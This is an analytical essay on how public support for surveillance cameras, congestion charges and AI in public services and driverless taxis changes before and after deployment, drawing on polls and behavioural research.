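LiveView Technologies, a Utah company, also drew a flattering conclusion from a Harris Poll of 2,089 adults that it commissioned. Its report said that Americans endorse targeted surveillance technology and oppose the "unchecked, indiscriminate" kind, according to KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*. Few people would endorse something described as indiscriminate. Critics object to plate readers precisely because they record everybody, so both sides could claim this result.

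Progressive groups paid for some of the least favourable polls. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found opposition ahead by 23 points with 17% unsure, or about 53% to 30%. It also reported that 55% of voters agreed that fighting crime shouldn't require "putting everyone under constant surveillance". That phrase invites agreement, so the result is better evidence of the argument's popularity than of views on the cameras. The plain question about police use is more reliable, and its result is close to one from the National Policing Institute, which has no obvious reason to make police technology look bad. Political sponsorship therefore doesn't seem to explain the opposition.

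Unlike the other polls, CivicScience's found more supporters than opponents in the middle of the controversy. It asked about plate readers in general and used Flock only as an example, while YouGov and the National Policing Institute asked about cameras in people's own communities. People may well approve of a police tool in general but not want it on their street.

Some polls about the cameras provide no evidence of public opinion. Blue Wave America's *Official Flock Camera Poll* tells each visitor that they are one of five supporters in their city invited to respond. It asks whether they are concerned that the Trump administration could use the cameras to surveil Americans, and ends with a request for a donation.

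### Immigration, abortion and officers who stalked their partners

The early opposition was over immigration enforcement. In September 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 adults about local governments sharing plate data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. If the answers are listed in YouGov's usual order, from strong support to not sure, 40% were in favour and 45% against. YouGov also found an even split, 42% to 42%, on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) using plate data to track undocumented immigrants. Most people reportedly supported the cameras that year, but the public was divided over one of the ways police could use them.

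By February 2026 some cities were dropping their contracts as President Trump's immigration crackdown escalated, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). A town might buy cameras to recover stolen cars and then find that they were helping with deportations, a form of function creep that its council hadn't necessarily planned for.

Abortion investigations raised the same problem. A Texas police officer used the nationwide network to search several states for a woman suspected of ending her own pregnancy, according to Ban Flock Cameras, a campaign site that draws on work by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Residents of a state where abortion is legal could therefore find that their local cameras had helped another state's police investigate an abortion.

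People could object to officers misusing licence plate readers whatever their views on immigration or abortion. Tangle (2026), a politics newsletter, collected several cases, including an officer who tracked his estranged wife's movements more than 700 times and another who shared an undercover agent's plate details with a suspected drug dealer. In August 2026, the Washington Post published an investigation of officers who had used the camera network for stalking. Three Arizona cities said that month they were looking into their own officers' use of the cameras.

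Online attention to Flock surged before the Post's stalking investigation appeared on 2 August, so the investigation alone doesn't explain the turn in opinion. Infegy, a company that analyses social media, counted 356,006 posts about Flock between August 2025 and August 2026, 36% of them in July. At least five separate Flock stories broke within thirty days. The number of posts measures attention rather than opinion, but the timing fits with the large number of voters who formed an opinion over the following weeks.

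The scandals may have drawn people's attention to a system they disliked for other reasons. Navigator asked voters to choose their three biggest concerns from a list of eight. A third chose the collection of information on people not suspected of a crime, a third chose the lack of consent, and 32% chose the government's ability to track where people go every day. About 24% chose stalking by people with access to the data. If this is right, punishing the officers responsible wouldn't win over most opponents, because they object to the cameras even when everyone follows the rules.

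Opposition also crossed party lines, unlike opinion on many other forms of surveillance. *The bipartisan rise of Flock cameras as a political issue* (Merica, 2026) quotes a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan and a Republican congressman in Texas making nearly the same complaint. In Navigator's poll, majorities of independents (70%), Democrats (66%) and Republicans (55%) were concerned about the cameras. Trump's most committed supporters were the only partisan group with more people for the cameras than against them, by 46% to 40%. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that Trump himself said he liked them.

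The parties seem to oppose the readers for different reasons, however. The widest political gap in the National Policing Institute's survey was over worry about ICE getting the data, with about 72 points between very liberal and conservative respondents. Opponents from both parties could agree to remove a camera but disagree about which limits would make it acceptable.

### What police would lose

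Police value the readers because a plate number is often the best lead they have. If a witness remembers part of a plate, or only the colour and make of a truck, officers can search for it in minutes instead of going door to door for private footage. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. The police case is popular when it is about particular crimes, as more than four in five people accept the cameras for finding children, solving violent crimes and recovering stolen cars.

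It is harder to say how many of those million investigations would have failed without the cameras, because helping with a case can mean anything from identifying a murderer to confirming something detectives already knew. Flock also advertises a 56% fall in crime in one California city and a 52% fall in robberies in Cobb County, Georgia, according to The Blaze. Without a comparison with similar places that had no cameras, neither figure shows how much of the fall Flock's cameras caused. The economist Joaquin Urrego told Carbonaro that cameras might only move crime into the next neighbourhood.

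Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that police abuse existed before his company and that Flock built the tools to find it. He has a point, since an officer who follows his wife in a patrol car leaves no search log. But a log protects people only if someone reads it, and in one of the headlines that Merica lists, the Post said that police departments hadn't been looking for abuse and that its own reporters had done it for them. Langley now wants states to make illegal use of the data a crime, which would restrict officers but leave the cameras in place.

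### Few agencies have given the cameras up

Between August 2021 and May 2026, cities and other customers ended 82 Flock contracts in 28 states, according to the Ban Flock Cameras site. That is equal to less than 2% of the number of agencies that use the company's technology, which is about 5,000. Opponents have reason to make the list as long as possible, so it probably omits few cancellations that made the news.

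The count stops before the summer, and cancellations have continued since. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that has campaigned for many of them, keeps a state-by-state list, last updated on 18 November 2026. In Arizona, Flagstaff's council voted unanimously to cancel in December 2025, and Chandler announced in August 2026 that it would stop using the cameras. But even if ten times as many agencies had cancelled as in the May count, that would be only about one in six.

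Meanwhile the network seems to have grown. DeFlock's map showed more than 133,000 readers in August 2026, up from just over 97,000 in an earlier count also reported by The Blaze. The true growth is smaller, because some of the increase must come from volunteers finding cameras that were already there, especially once the controversy brought in more of them to help.

Cancelling a contract doesn't always mean giving up plate readers. Denver switched from Flock to Axon, another police technology company. When Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles opposed a possible Flock contract, she said the city's police should find "another company that doesn't share data". Both cities objected more to Flock and its network than to the cameras. Leaving Flock also doesn't settle what happens to records that other agencies have already obtained.

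State laws may eventually matter more than cancellations. By spring 2026, lawmakers in at least 16 states had introduced bills that year to regulate the readers, and three states had passed them. Washington's law is among the strictest. According to Stop Flock, another campaign site, it limits use of the cameras to felonies and gross misdemeanours, requires police to delete the data after 21 days, forbids its use for immigration enforcement and bans cameras near schools and healthcare facilities. Those limits are close to what most people in the National Policing Institute's survey wanted.

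Several agencies in Washington State turned off their plate readers, although the state's law didn't ban them. Spokane County deactivated nearly 100 cameras in April 2026, and Pierce County, Renton, Redmond and Lynnwood followed. The governor had signed the law with support from both parties months before the national polls turned, so these shutdowns can't be a response to the summer's sharp fall in support. Members of Congress have proposed tighter regulation and an outright ban, and Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill to end federal funding for the cameras.

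## Why does deployment change people's minds?

Support for road charges seems to rise after launch mainly because the charge has become the status quo. Researchers in Gothenburg tried to separate the possible causes of the rise and found that none of it came from benefits being larger than people had expected. Some of the causes can fade or reverse, so a system that people accept out of habit or inattention can lose support when they hear that officials have misused it.

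Most of the possible explanations predict the same rise in acceptance, so one poll before launch and one after can't distinguish between them. The explanations differ in who should change their mind, and when.

| Cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | People find out what the system does | Support rises most among people who benefit, and falls if the system disappoints |
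| Fears that do not come true | The expected problems fail to appear | Opposition falls soon after launch, most among people who expected to suffer |
| Status quo effect | The system becomes the arrangement that any alternative has to beat | Support rises even among people who see no benefit |
| Rationalisation | People find reasons to like a fact they must live with | Support jumps when the system takes effect, before anyone has learned much |
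| Reactance | People resent a restriction they might still stop | Support dips before launch, most among the people restricted |
| Fading attention | The news moves on | Opponents drift to "don't know", and may return when the news does |
| New information about misuse | People hear of harms they hadn't known about | Support falls, possibly years after launch |

### Did people learn that the charge was good?

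Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) concluded that acceptance of Stockholm's congestion charge rose because people had experienced positive consequences. Before the trial, acceptance depended on how people expected the charge to affect their own car use and finances. Afterwards, it depended on how they thought the charge had affected their car use and parking.

But opinion and experience influence each other. Someone who comes to like a charge for another reason may start noticing empty parking spaces. Börjesson described this to KTH, her university in Stockholm, as a "feedback loop" in which people who like the charge are more likely to believe it works, and vice versa.

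*The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij et al., 2009) found that a better understanding of the charge's concrete effects was not a main reason for the shift in opinion. Personal experience seemed to matter because it showed people what the charge meant for their own well-being. If so, a trial can change opinion in a way that explaining the policy beforehand can't.

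*Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (Mistra Urban Futures, 2017) reports that the city's congestion charge made no difference to how satisfied affected people were with their travel. Their opinion of the charge improved anyway, both among those who changed how they travelled and among those who kept driving and paid. Better commutes can't explain this, but people may have changed their minds because their commutes turned out no worse than before.

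Before Stockholm's congestion charge trial, people expected crowded public transport, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, and many found it hard to picture how they would have to rearrange their lives. Once the trial began, life went on more or less as usual. In London, average support rose from 39% in the three months before the congestion charge to 53.5% in four months after it, according to a table in *Controversial policies* (van Wee, Annema and van Barneveld, 2023). One reason the paper lists is that fewer people felt any effect than had expected to.

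Something similar happened with Scotland's smoking ban. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* reports whether workers expected the ban to hurt business in public bars and whether, after it took effect, they thought it had. The share who agreed fell from 71% to 23% among workers over 30, and from 42% to 18% among younger workers. But the younger workers also became more doubtful that the law would encourage smokers to quit.

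Relief of this kind should be strongest among people who had something to lose, but support in Stockholm also rose among people without a car. Eliasson acknowledges in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that they may have been relieved about the trains, but doubts that this explains such a large and lasting rise in every group.

### How researchers divided up the change in Gothenburg

In November 2012, two months before Gothenburg's charge began, researchers sent a postal survey to a random sample of residents, and a year later they sent a similar one to a new sample. Excluding the undecided, support rose from 33% to 50%. The question covered both the charge and the transport projects it was meant to pay for.

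Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used the two surveys to estimate how much each of several causes had contributed:

- benefits and costs that differed from what people had expected
- the use of the revenue
- reframing, meaning that people came to see the charge as a different kind of measure
- changes in related attitudes, such as those to the environment, equity, taxation and pricing in general

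Some of these contributed, but the main cause was the status quo effect. None of the change came from benefits being larger than expected, which had been the usual explanation. Börjesson and colleagues tested that explanation and rejected it, but Van Wee and colleagues' table still lists larger benefits among this study's reasons for the rise.

*Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) compared Gothenburg with Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon. The surveys in all four cities included statements about topics other than road charges, such as whether taxes are too high, whether motor traffic threatens nature and whether it is fair to charge for places on a crowded ferry. Hess and Börjesson used the answers to estimate four underlying attitudes: to the environment, taxation, equity and pricing. They then modelled how these attitudes, together with how often a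 person paid or would pay, affected how that person would vote.

The model gives each person a score and uses thresholds to convert it into an answer, from "certainly no" for the lowest scores, through "probably no" and so on, to "certainly yes" for the highest. Support in Gothenburg could therefore have risen because people's attitudes changed, because those attitudes came to affect the score differently, or because the thresholds moved.

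The attitudes hardly changed. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that motor traffic is a large threat to nature was 4.5 in both 2012 and 2013. The largest change was in agreement that Swedish taxes are too high, which fell from 4.5 to 4.2. The attitudes also affected the vote in much the same way before and after. But the thresholds for a favourable answer shifted, so someone with the same values and expected toll payments answered more favourably in 2013 than a similar person had in 2012. Hess and Börjesson call this "status quo acceptance".

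That is good evidence about what didn't change, but weaker evidence about what did. The model doesn't measure the status quo effect directly, so the term covers whatever is left after accounting for the measured attitudes and payments. Rationalisation, fading reactance or relief that nothing terrible had happened would also lower the thresholds. Börjesson and colleagues did allow for costs that differed from expectations, which accounts for some of the relief. Both papers use the same Gothenburg surveys, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

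A separate study, *The road to acceptance* (Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues, 2016), did follow the same people, in a panel survey of 4,738 respondents with two waves before the charge and one after. Attitudes improved here too. People learned that the system was easier to use and had fewer bad outcomes than they had expected. But the variable that best explained the change was value-expressive beliefs, which concern what the charge stands for and whether that fits a person's values.

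The two teams agree that practical results were not the main reason acceptance of the charge rose. Börjesson attributes the rise to the charge already being in place, and says people's values and beliefs stayed roughly the same. Schuitema and colleagues instead attribute it to emotion and values.

Börjesson's account seems more persuasive on the main point. Van Wee and colleagues consider value-expressive beliefs a rather vague concept, and they warn that explaining support by attitudes can be circular. A person who likes the charge will probably also say that it fits their values, but that doesn't explain why they like it. The panel's evidence on ease of use and bad outcomes is more concrete, and it is a reason not to attribute the whole rise to the status quo effect.

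### What the status quo effect consists of

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named status quo bias in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when it was presented as the one already in place.

Loss aversion is one likely reason. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they judge losses relative to their current situation. Suppose a €2 road charge saves a driver time worth €2 to them, and losses feel twice as large as gains. Before launch, the time saved is a gain of €2 and the charge is a loss that feels like €4, so the driver opposes the charge. After launch, abolishing the charge would gain the driver €2 but lose the time, which now feels like a loss of €4, so the driver opposes abolition, even though the costs and benefits are the same and the driver has learned nothing new.

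That explanation fits drivers who think they are saving time. It can't explain why support also rose among Stockholmers who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, since they had no time saving to lose. Familiarity or a dislike of reopening a settled argument seems a more likely reason for their change of mind.

*Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* (Hamrak and Simonovits, 2026) shows how strongly people can favor existing arrangements. In an experiment, the researchers asked 2,016 Americans whether various real drugs, and invented drugs with randomly assigned properties, should be legal. They then compared each real drug with an equally harmful invented one. Support for keeping aspirin, tobacco and alcohol legal was 24 to 62 points higher than for their invented equivalents. Support for legalizing five illegal drugs was 8 to 19 points lower than for their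 equivalents.

Those gaps would probably be smaller for cameras, because alcohol has been customary for centuries and many respondents drink it. An advantage of the design over the Swedish surveys is that researchers could hold a drug's harms constant, while the surveys couldn't compare a city's road charge with a hypothetical equivalent.

### Rationalisation and reactance

If people rationalise a policy, warming to it because it is now a fact, their opinion of it should improve within days of it taking effect. Laurin (2018) tested this prediction in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, using three events in the United States and Canada. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes.

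| Event | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles | 29 residents just before, 50 others the following week | More positive about the ban afterwards |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios | 127 smokers two days before, 121 others two days after | Those asked after the ban played down how much they used to smoke in the banned places |
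| President Trump's inauguration in 2017 | 621 Americans, each asked twice before and once after | Nearly twice as many became more positive as became more negative |

The smokers had all described their habits in an earlier survey. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that those asked again just before the ban gave much the same answers, while those asked just after it remembered smoking less in the newly banned places than they had first said. If you decide you never smoked much on patios anyway, the ban seems like a small loss. Stockholm's drivers may have done something similar when they underestimated how many car trips they had given up.

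The inauguration study is the strongest of the three. Laurin preregistered it, publishing the design and planned analysis in advance, and followed the same people throughout. Learning is an unlikely explanation for the shift, because it also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. But "nearly twice as many" doesn't show how far anyone moved, and a person who came to loathe Trump slightly less counts as more positive. New presidents also often get a temporary rise in approval, and three days is too short to see it end.

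The bottle study is much weaker. Its first group had only 29 people, so the margin of error on any percentage would be about 18 points. Laurin also recruited different people before and after, through Facebook advertisements.

Laurin concluded from these studies that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate the opposition it meets afterwards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* applied this to New York years before its road charge began, predicting that motorists would come to view the charge at least slightly more positively, however it affected their commute. City voters did become less opposed after the launch, but suburban voters showed no sign of doing so.

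An earlier pair of experiments may explain why people sometimes resist a change more strongly instead of accepting it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

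Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain were more positive about lower limits (standardised coefficient 0.26), and those who thought it could still fail were more negative (−0.18), though the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among frequent drivers, the coefficients were about 0.4 and −0.4. Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction.

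The second experiment, with 258 Americans, was about banning phone use while driving. People cared less about being able to use their phones when the ban was certain, but more when officials might still vote it down, even if the chance of that was described as small. Neither reaction appeared when the ban was in India. Even a small chance of stopping a restriction may therefore be enough to strengthen opposition to it.

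The groups were small, with roughly 25 people in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and they were reacting to laws they had only read about. The 2018 studies support the rationalisation half of the theory but don't test the reactance half. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, by Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, tested some of the older research behind rationalisation. It repeated a classic experiment in which people write an essay against their own view, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. According to dissonance theory, people should change their minds more if they feel they chose to write the essay, but the replication found no significant difference. Laurin's studies had a different design, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason to want independent replications of them.

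Stockholm fits the theory badly in two ways. Reactance should be strongest among the people a policy restricts, but support fell most before launch among car owners who didn't expect to pay. Laurin and colleagues also count a restriction as uncertain if it is temporary or might be repealed. Stockholm's trial was both, so support should have stayed low until the vote, but it jumped within four months. Anger at the mayor's broken promise and months of hostile newspaper coverage probably explain more of the slump than reactance does.

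The next rise, between 2006 and 2007, fits this explanation better. By then the charge's future was settled, and opponents had little reason to keep opposing it. Eliasson also cites a study by Schade and Baum in which people were more positive about road pricing when they believed it was inevitable.

### When attention fades, and when it returns

Stockholm's congestion charge was in the headlines almost daily for four years, and then the press lost interest. More people began to answer "don't know" when asked how they would vote and whether the charge reduced congestion.

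People also become less able to compare conditions before and after deployment. Eliasson notes that 20–25% of Stockholm's workforce start or change jobs in a given year and 15–20% of the population move house, so each year fewer residents still make a journey they made before the charge. The rest can't easily judge whether the charge helped them, and they have little reason to be angry about it.

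People can appear to accept a system when they have only stopped thinking about it. This is the least secure kind of acceptance, because they haven't decided in the system's favour. When licence plate readers returned to the news in the summer of 2026, most Americans who formed an opinion seem to have been hostile to them.

The closest experimental evidence on how much bad news can reduce support for a familiar system is again about drugs. In a second survey of 3,037 people, Hamrak and Simonovits told some of them how harmful experts considered a particular drug. This lowered support for legal alcohol by 17.7 points and for legal tobacco by 12.9. These are large drops for one piece of information, but they removed only about a third of the advantage the two drugs had over their invented equivalents.

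People tend to think illegal drugs are more harmful than experts do, but giving them accurate information produced no significant rise in support for legalisation. Bad news about a legal drug did change opinion. This suggests that a scandal can seriously damage support for a surveillance system without removing all the advantage it gains from being established. The comparison is limited, because a police officer who uses a camera network to stalk his wife has abused the public's trust, and learning that alcohol is more harmful than expected involves no such betrayal.

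### Can officials get the effect in advance?

If people come to accept road charges after launch, officials could try telling them about this change beforehand. Frondel, Helmers and Sommer (2025), in *Fostering the Acceptance of Congestion Charges*, tested this approach in seven European countries in late 2022, with 15,822 participants. They told one randomly chosen group that support had risen in cities that introduced a charge. A second group read about the charges' effects on traffic problems, and a third received neither message. All participants then said whether they approved of a congestion charge.

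| Approve of a charge | No information | Told that support rose elsewhere | Told that charges work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 34.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| United Kingdom | 34.0% | 41.2% | 43.3% |
| Poland | 29.7% | 28.5% | 25.6% |
| Greece | 27.2% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| Spain | 24.4% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| Italy | 22.3% | 25.4% | 29.1% |
| France | 18.4% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

News of rising support increased approval by about 5 percentage points, and evidence that charges work increased it by about 6.5, when each country is given equal weight. Frondel and colleagues report effects of 7.1% and 9.3% "on average", but those figures are percentage-point estimates for the United Kingdom, the baseline country in their model. In Poland neither message increased approval, and the effect of the evidence that charges work was significantly lower than in Britain.

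So believing that acceptance ratchets can raise acceptance a little. But the gain is much smaller than the 17 to 19 point rises in Gothenburg and Stockholm after launch, and support didn't reach a majority in any country. Participants also answered right after reading the message, with no opponent there to dispute it. The size of the charge mattered far more than the message. When participants in Britain were asked about specific daily charges, 46.5% were willing to pay £2 and 23.7% were willing to pay £10.

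### An illustration of how far opinion must fall

A simple model shows what the rise in support means for removing a system. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of anything a survey measured directly.

Suppose a person supports a system if

v + bD > 0

Here v is how much the person likes the system on its merits, D is 0 before deployment and 1 afterwards, and b is the extra support that comes with deployment, from all causes combined. Across the population, v is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

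Just before Stockholm's trial, 34% of people with an opinion supported the charge, which implies an average v of −0.41. Four months into the trial, 53% supported it, which implies an average v + b of 0.08, so b is about 0.49. Support later rose to 68%, which implies a b of about 0.88.

A system in use loses its majority only if the average v falls below −b. The last column below shows how low support for adopting the system would be at that point if it had never been deployed.

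| | Before | After | b | Support for adoption at which retention loses its majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg, 2012 to 2013 | 33% | 50% | 0.44 | 33% |
| Stockholm, 2005 to 2006 | 34% | 53% | 0.49 | 31% |
| Stockholm, 2005 to 2011 | 34% | 68% | 0.88 | 19% |

Gothenburg's charge had no margin of support, so almost any bad news would have put supporters in the minority. Stockholm's charge in 2006 was only slightly safer. By 2011, retention would have lost its majority only if v had fallen enough to cut support for adoption from 34% to about 19%. That is a large fall, but a possible one. The 2016 price rise cut support from just over 70% to 60%, which used up roughly half of the charge's peak margin.

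In the model, bad news lowers v but not b, an assumption that favors the operator. If a scandal also removed a third of b, as the health information did for alcohol and tobacco, the bar in the bottom row would rise from 19% to about 28%. If b were mostly inattention, a month of bad headlines could remove nearly all of it.

### When to expect a rise, a standstill or a fall

Support should rise when a system starts on a known date, people notice it, and the harm they feared hasn't appeared after enough time for it to do so. It should rise further once the decision looks final. Road charges often meet these conditions. Van Wee and colleagues found no published study in which support fell after a road charge began, but they don't rule it out. Studies in this area commonly follow up after one year, which leaves little time for support to fall.

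Deployment should change opinion little when people already know the system, which may be why opinion didn't shift when Bergen introduced new toll prices. It should also change little when people haven't noticed the system. A camera network that spreads town by town has no first day on which residents might start to rationalise it or find that their fears were wrong.

A change in the terms should reduce support, because the status quo effect then works against the operator. People are used to the old price or purpose, so they have to be persuaded again to accept a higher price or a new use of the data. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion*, which followed car owners in Gothenburg, found that those who paid more had a lower opinion of the charge, but that its perceived fairness and expected benefits mattered more than the amount paid. An increase that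 people consider fair may therefore reduce support less than one that seems designed just to raise revenue.

Support should fall most where it depended on people not knowing about the system. People who first hear of a system through reports of its abuse have no memory of living with it for years without problems to weigh against those reports. If the next town has just cancelled its contract, removal also looks possible, and Laurin and colleagues would expect people to resist in that situation.

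## Do the findings carry over to AI that makes decisions in public services?

Some of the findings carry over. The best evidence about AI that acts without a person's approval comes from San Francisco, where support for driverless taxis rose from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in 2025. But anyone in the city can see the taxis, and nobody has to ride in one. AI that helps to decide benefits or medical claims is much harder to notice. No survey seems to have followed the people affected by such a system from before its launch to after it. In Britain, worry about this kind of AI has grown, although most people haven't heard of it.

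### Who makes the decision?

Officials nearly always say that a person makes the decisions. Hongo (2026), in *Medicare's AI Experiment*, reports that Medicare, the American public health insurer for older and disabled people, launched a programme in January 2026 that uses AI to evaluate requests for certain procedures. When Medicare announced the programme, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision to refuse a request. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the government for information about the programme. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, argue that the documents the foundation obtained show a need for stronger legal limits.

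A clinician's approval can mean anything from reading the whole file to clicking a button. An outsider can't judge how autonomous the programme is in practice without knowing how often clinicians overrule the software.

American states are also starting to use AI to check food assistance, which goes to roughly 36 million people. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that analyses cases and flags potential problems, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Flagging a case doesn't mean refusing benefits, but states have a financial reason to act on flags. Under a new federal law, most states that get at least 6% of payments wrong will eventually have to cover 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national error rate in 2025 was 10.62%, which includes underpayments, and most errors are unintentional.

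Britain's Home Office, which uses AI to support asylum decisions, faced a possible investigation in October 2026 after research by the campaign group Open Rights Group raised questions about safeguards (PYMNTS, 2026, *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases*). In the United States, officials who handle veterans' claims said in July that AI wouldn't replace human processors. A member of Congress replied that some staff had reported incorrect information from the tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

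None of these systems is clearly autonomous AI, since each officially leaves the decision to a person. Biały and colleagues found that people support AI more when they think it assists human work and are more sceptical when they think it replaces judgement. A poll about software that "helps staff process claims" will therefore probably find more support than one about software that refuses claims, even if both describe the same system. Many people also doubt that a human will stay in charge. In a 2025 survey across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 37% were confident that governments would keep human oversight of critical decisions and 36% weren't, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

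### British concern about AI in welfare

The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison in public services comes from two British surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that the share of people concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% by late 2024. The share who thought this use beneficial stayed roughly stable and was 47% in the later survey.

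Experience of the system can't explain much of that increase. Although AI was already in use for this purpose, only 18% had heard of this use, and awareness had not grown significantly since the earlier survey. Concern also rose about every other use that both surveys covered, including driverless cars and robotic care assistants, which hardly anyone in Britain had encountered. People seem to have become more worried about AI in general.

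The later sample added Northern Ireland and deliberately included more people on low incomes, with few digital skills or from ethnic minorities, although weighting corrected for this. Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK's population, so adding it can't have produced a 15-point rise. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the comparison as indicative, not conclusive. The result is decent evidence that acceptance wasn't growing, but it doesn't show that 59% wanted the system gone, because people could be concerned about it and still think it useful.

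The British government surveyed more than 4,000 people online in each of four rounds between 2021 and 2024. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) reports that the share who expected AI to have a positive impact on healthcare was 57% in 2022, 51% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. For education, the share rose from 39% in 2023 to 41% in 2024. By then, 53% thought that public services such as schools, hospitals and courts used AI at least sometimes. None of this looks like a ratchet, but the questions were about AI's likely effects, not about whether to introduce or keep a particular system.

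One result in the tracker could reflect either growing acceptance or the way the question was asked. Fewer people than in 2022 named healthcare, the police or social care as areas where governments need to manage AI carefully, and DSIT suggests that confidence may be increasing. But respondents chose their top three areas from a list, so fewer may have picked healthcare because more picked banking or self-driving cars, without anyone becoming less worried about healthcare.

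The department has since begun a much larger survey, with 30,698 respondents in its first year. DSIT (2026) makes no comparisons over time because the survey has no earlier results.

Other British polls are snapshots, and two from 2025 show how easily an agency could mistake a difference in wording for a rise in trust. In August, 29% of adults trusted the government to use AI for some of its tasks and 43% didn't, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025). In December, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, as Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*. The 11-point difference is probably due to the wording, because "the public sector" includes the National Health Service, which 85% of people trusted in the government's tracker, compared with 38% for the government itself. In the December poll, 41% also agreed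 that AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector.

The OECD survey listed six good outcomes of government AI, such as lower costs and fair treatment, and 35% of people were not confident of any of them. In the United Kingdom the figure was over 40%. The question was new in 2025, so there is no trend yet, but the results could become a useful baseline.

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

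Driverless taxis are a private service, but they are autonomous AI that makes its own decisions in traffic. Pedestrians and cyclists are exposed to those decisions whether or not they ever book a ride. GrowSF, a political group that welcomes the taxis, twice asked San Francisco voters whether they supported letting the taxis carry passengers in the city. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) gives both results, the later one from 802 voters.

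| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

A 23-point rise is larger than the rise in Stockholm during its trial and far too large to be sampling error. GrowSF prefers to cite a 45-point swing in net opinion, which adds the gain in supporters to the loss of opponents.

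Driverless cars were already carrying passengers by September 2023, though, so the baseline doesn't measure support before deployment. A month earlier, California's regulators had let two companies, Waymo and Cruise, charge for rides at all hours. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) says that incidents, particularly with Cruise, had fed public scepticism by then. The baseline may therefore be a low point, like the slump in support before a road charge starts, and support could have been higher when the cars were new.

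In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise never returned to San Francisco as a taxi service. A serious accident is the hardest test of a ratchet, and support for driverless taxis was much higher after this one than before it. However, because regulators had removed Cruise, voters in 2025 were judging a different fleet, mostly Waymo's. Part of the rise may therefore be a response to the removal of the worse operator.

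When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers. GrowSF concludes that good performance won over the most vocal critics. That may be right, but the two polls questioned different people, and only supporters gave reasons. Someone who had simply got used to the cars might also give safety as a reason.

In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights, and hundreds of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters the next year found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. The stoppage didn't produce a hostile majority, but the poll can't show whether support had dropped from 67%, because GrowSF's question had no "mixed"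 option. Support would have held steady if just under two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings would still have allowed the taxis.

Opinion is less favourable elsewhere. Waymo opened its service to the public in Los Angeles in late 2024, yet most residents of the county were still sceptical about safety in a survey of 1,280 people between February and May 2026 (MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). Only 5% reported a recent ride. The taxis serve only part of the county, so many residents may rarely see one. In San Diego, the city council called for more safeguards in September 2026, after news reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026)).

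San Francisco's rise has no comparison city, and the country as a whole may be warming to self-driving cars (Broderick (2026), *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*), so some of the increase might have happened without any taxis on the city's streets. A national poll in July 2025, the same month as GrowSF's, found that 56% of Americans were unlikely to try a driverless taxi (Marist Poll (2025), *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025*), but someone who is unwilling to ride in one doesn't necessarily want a ban.

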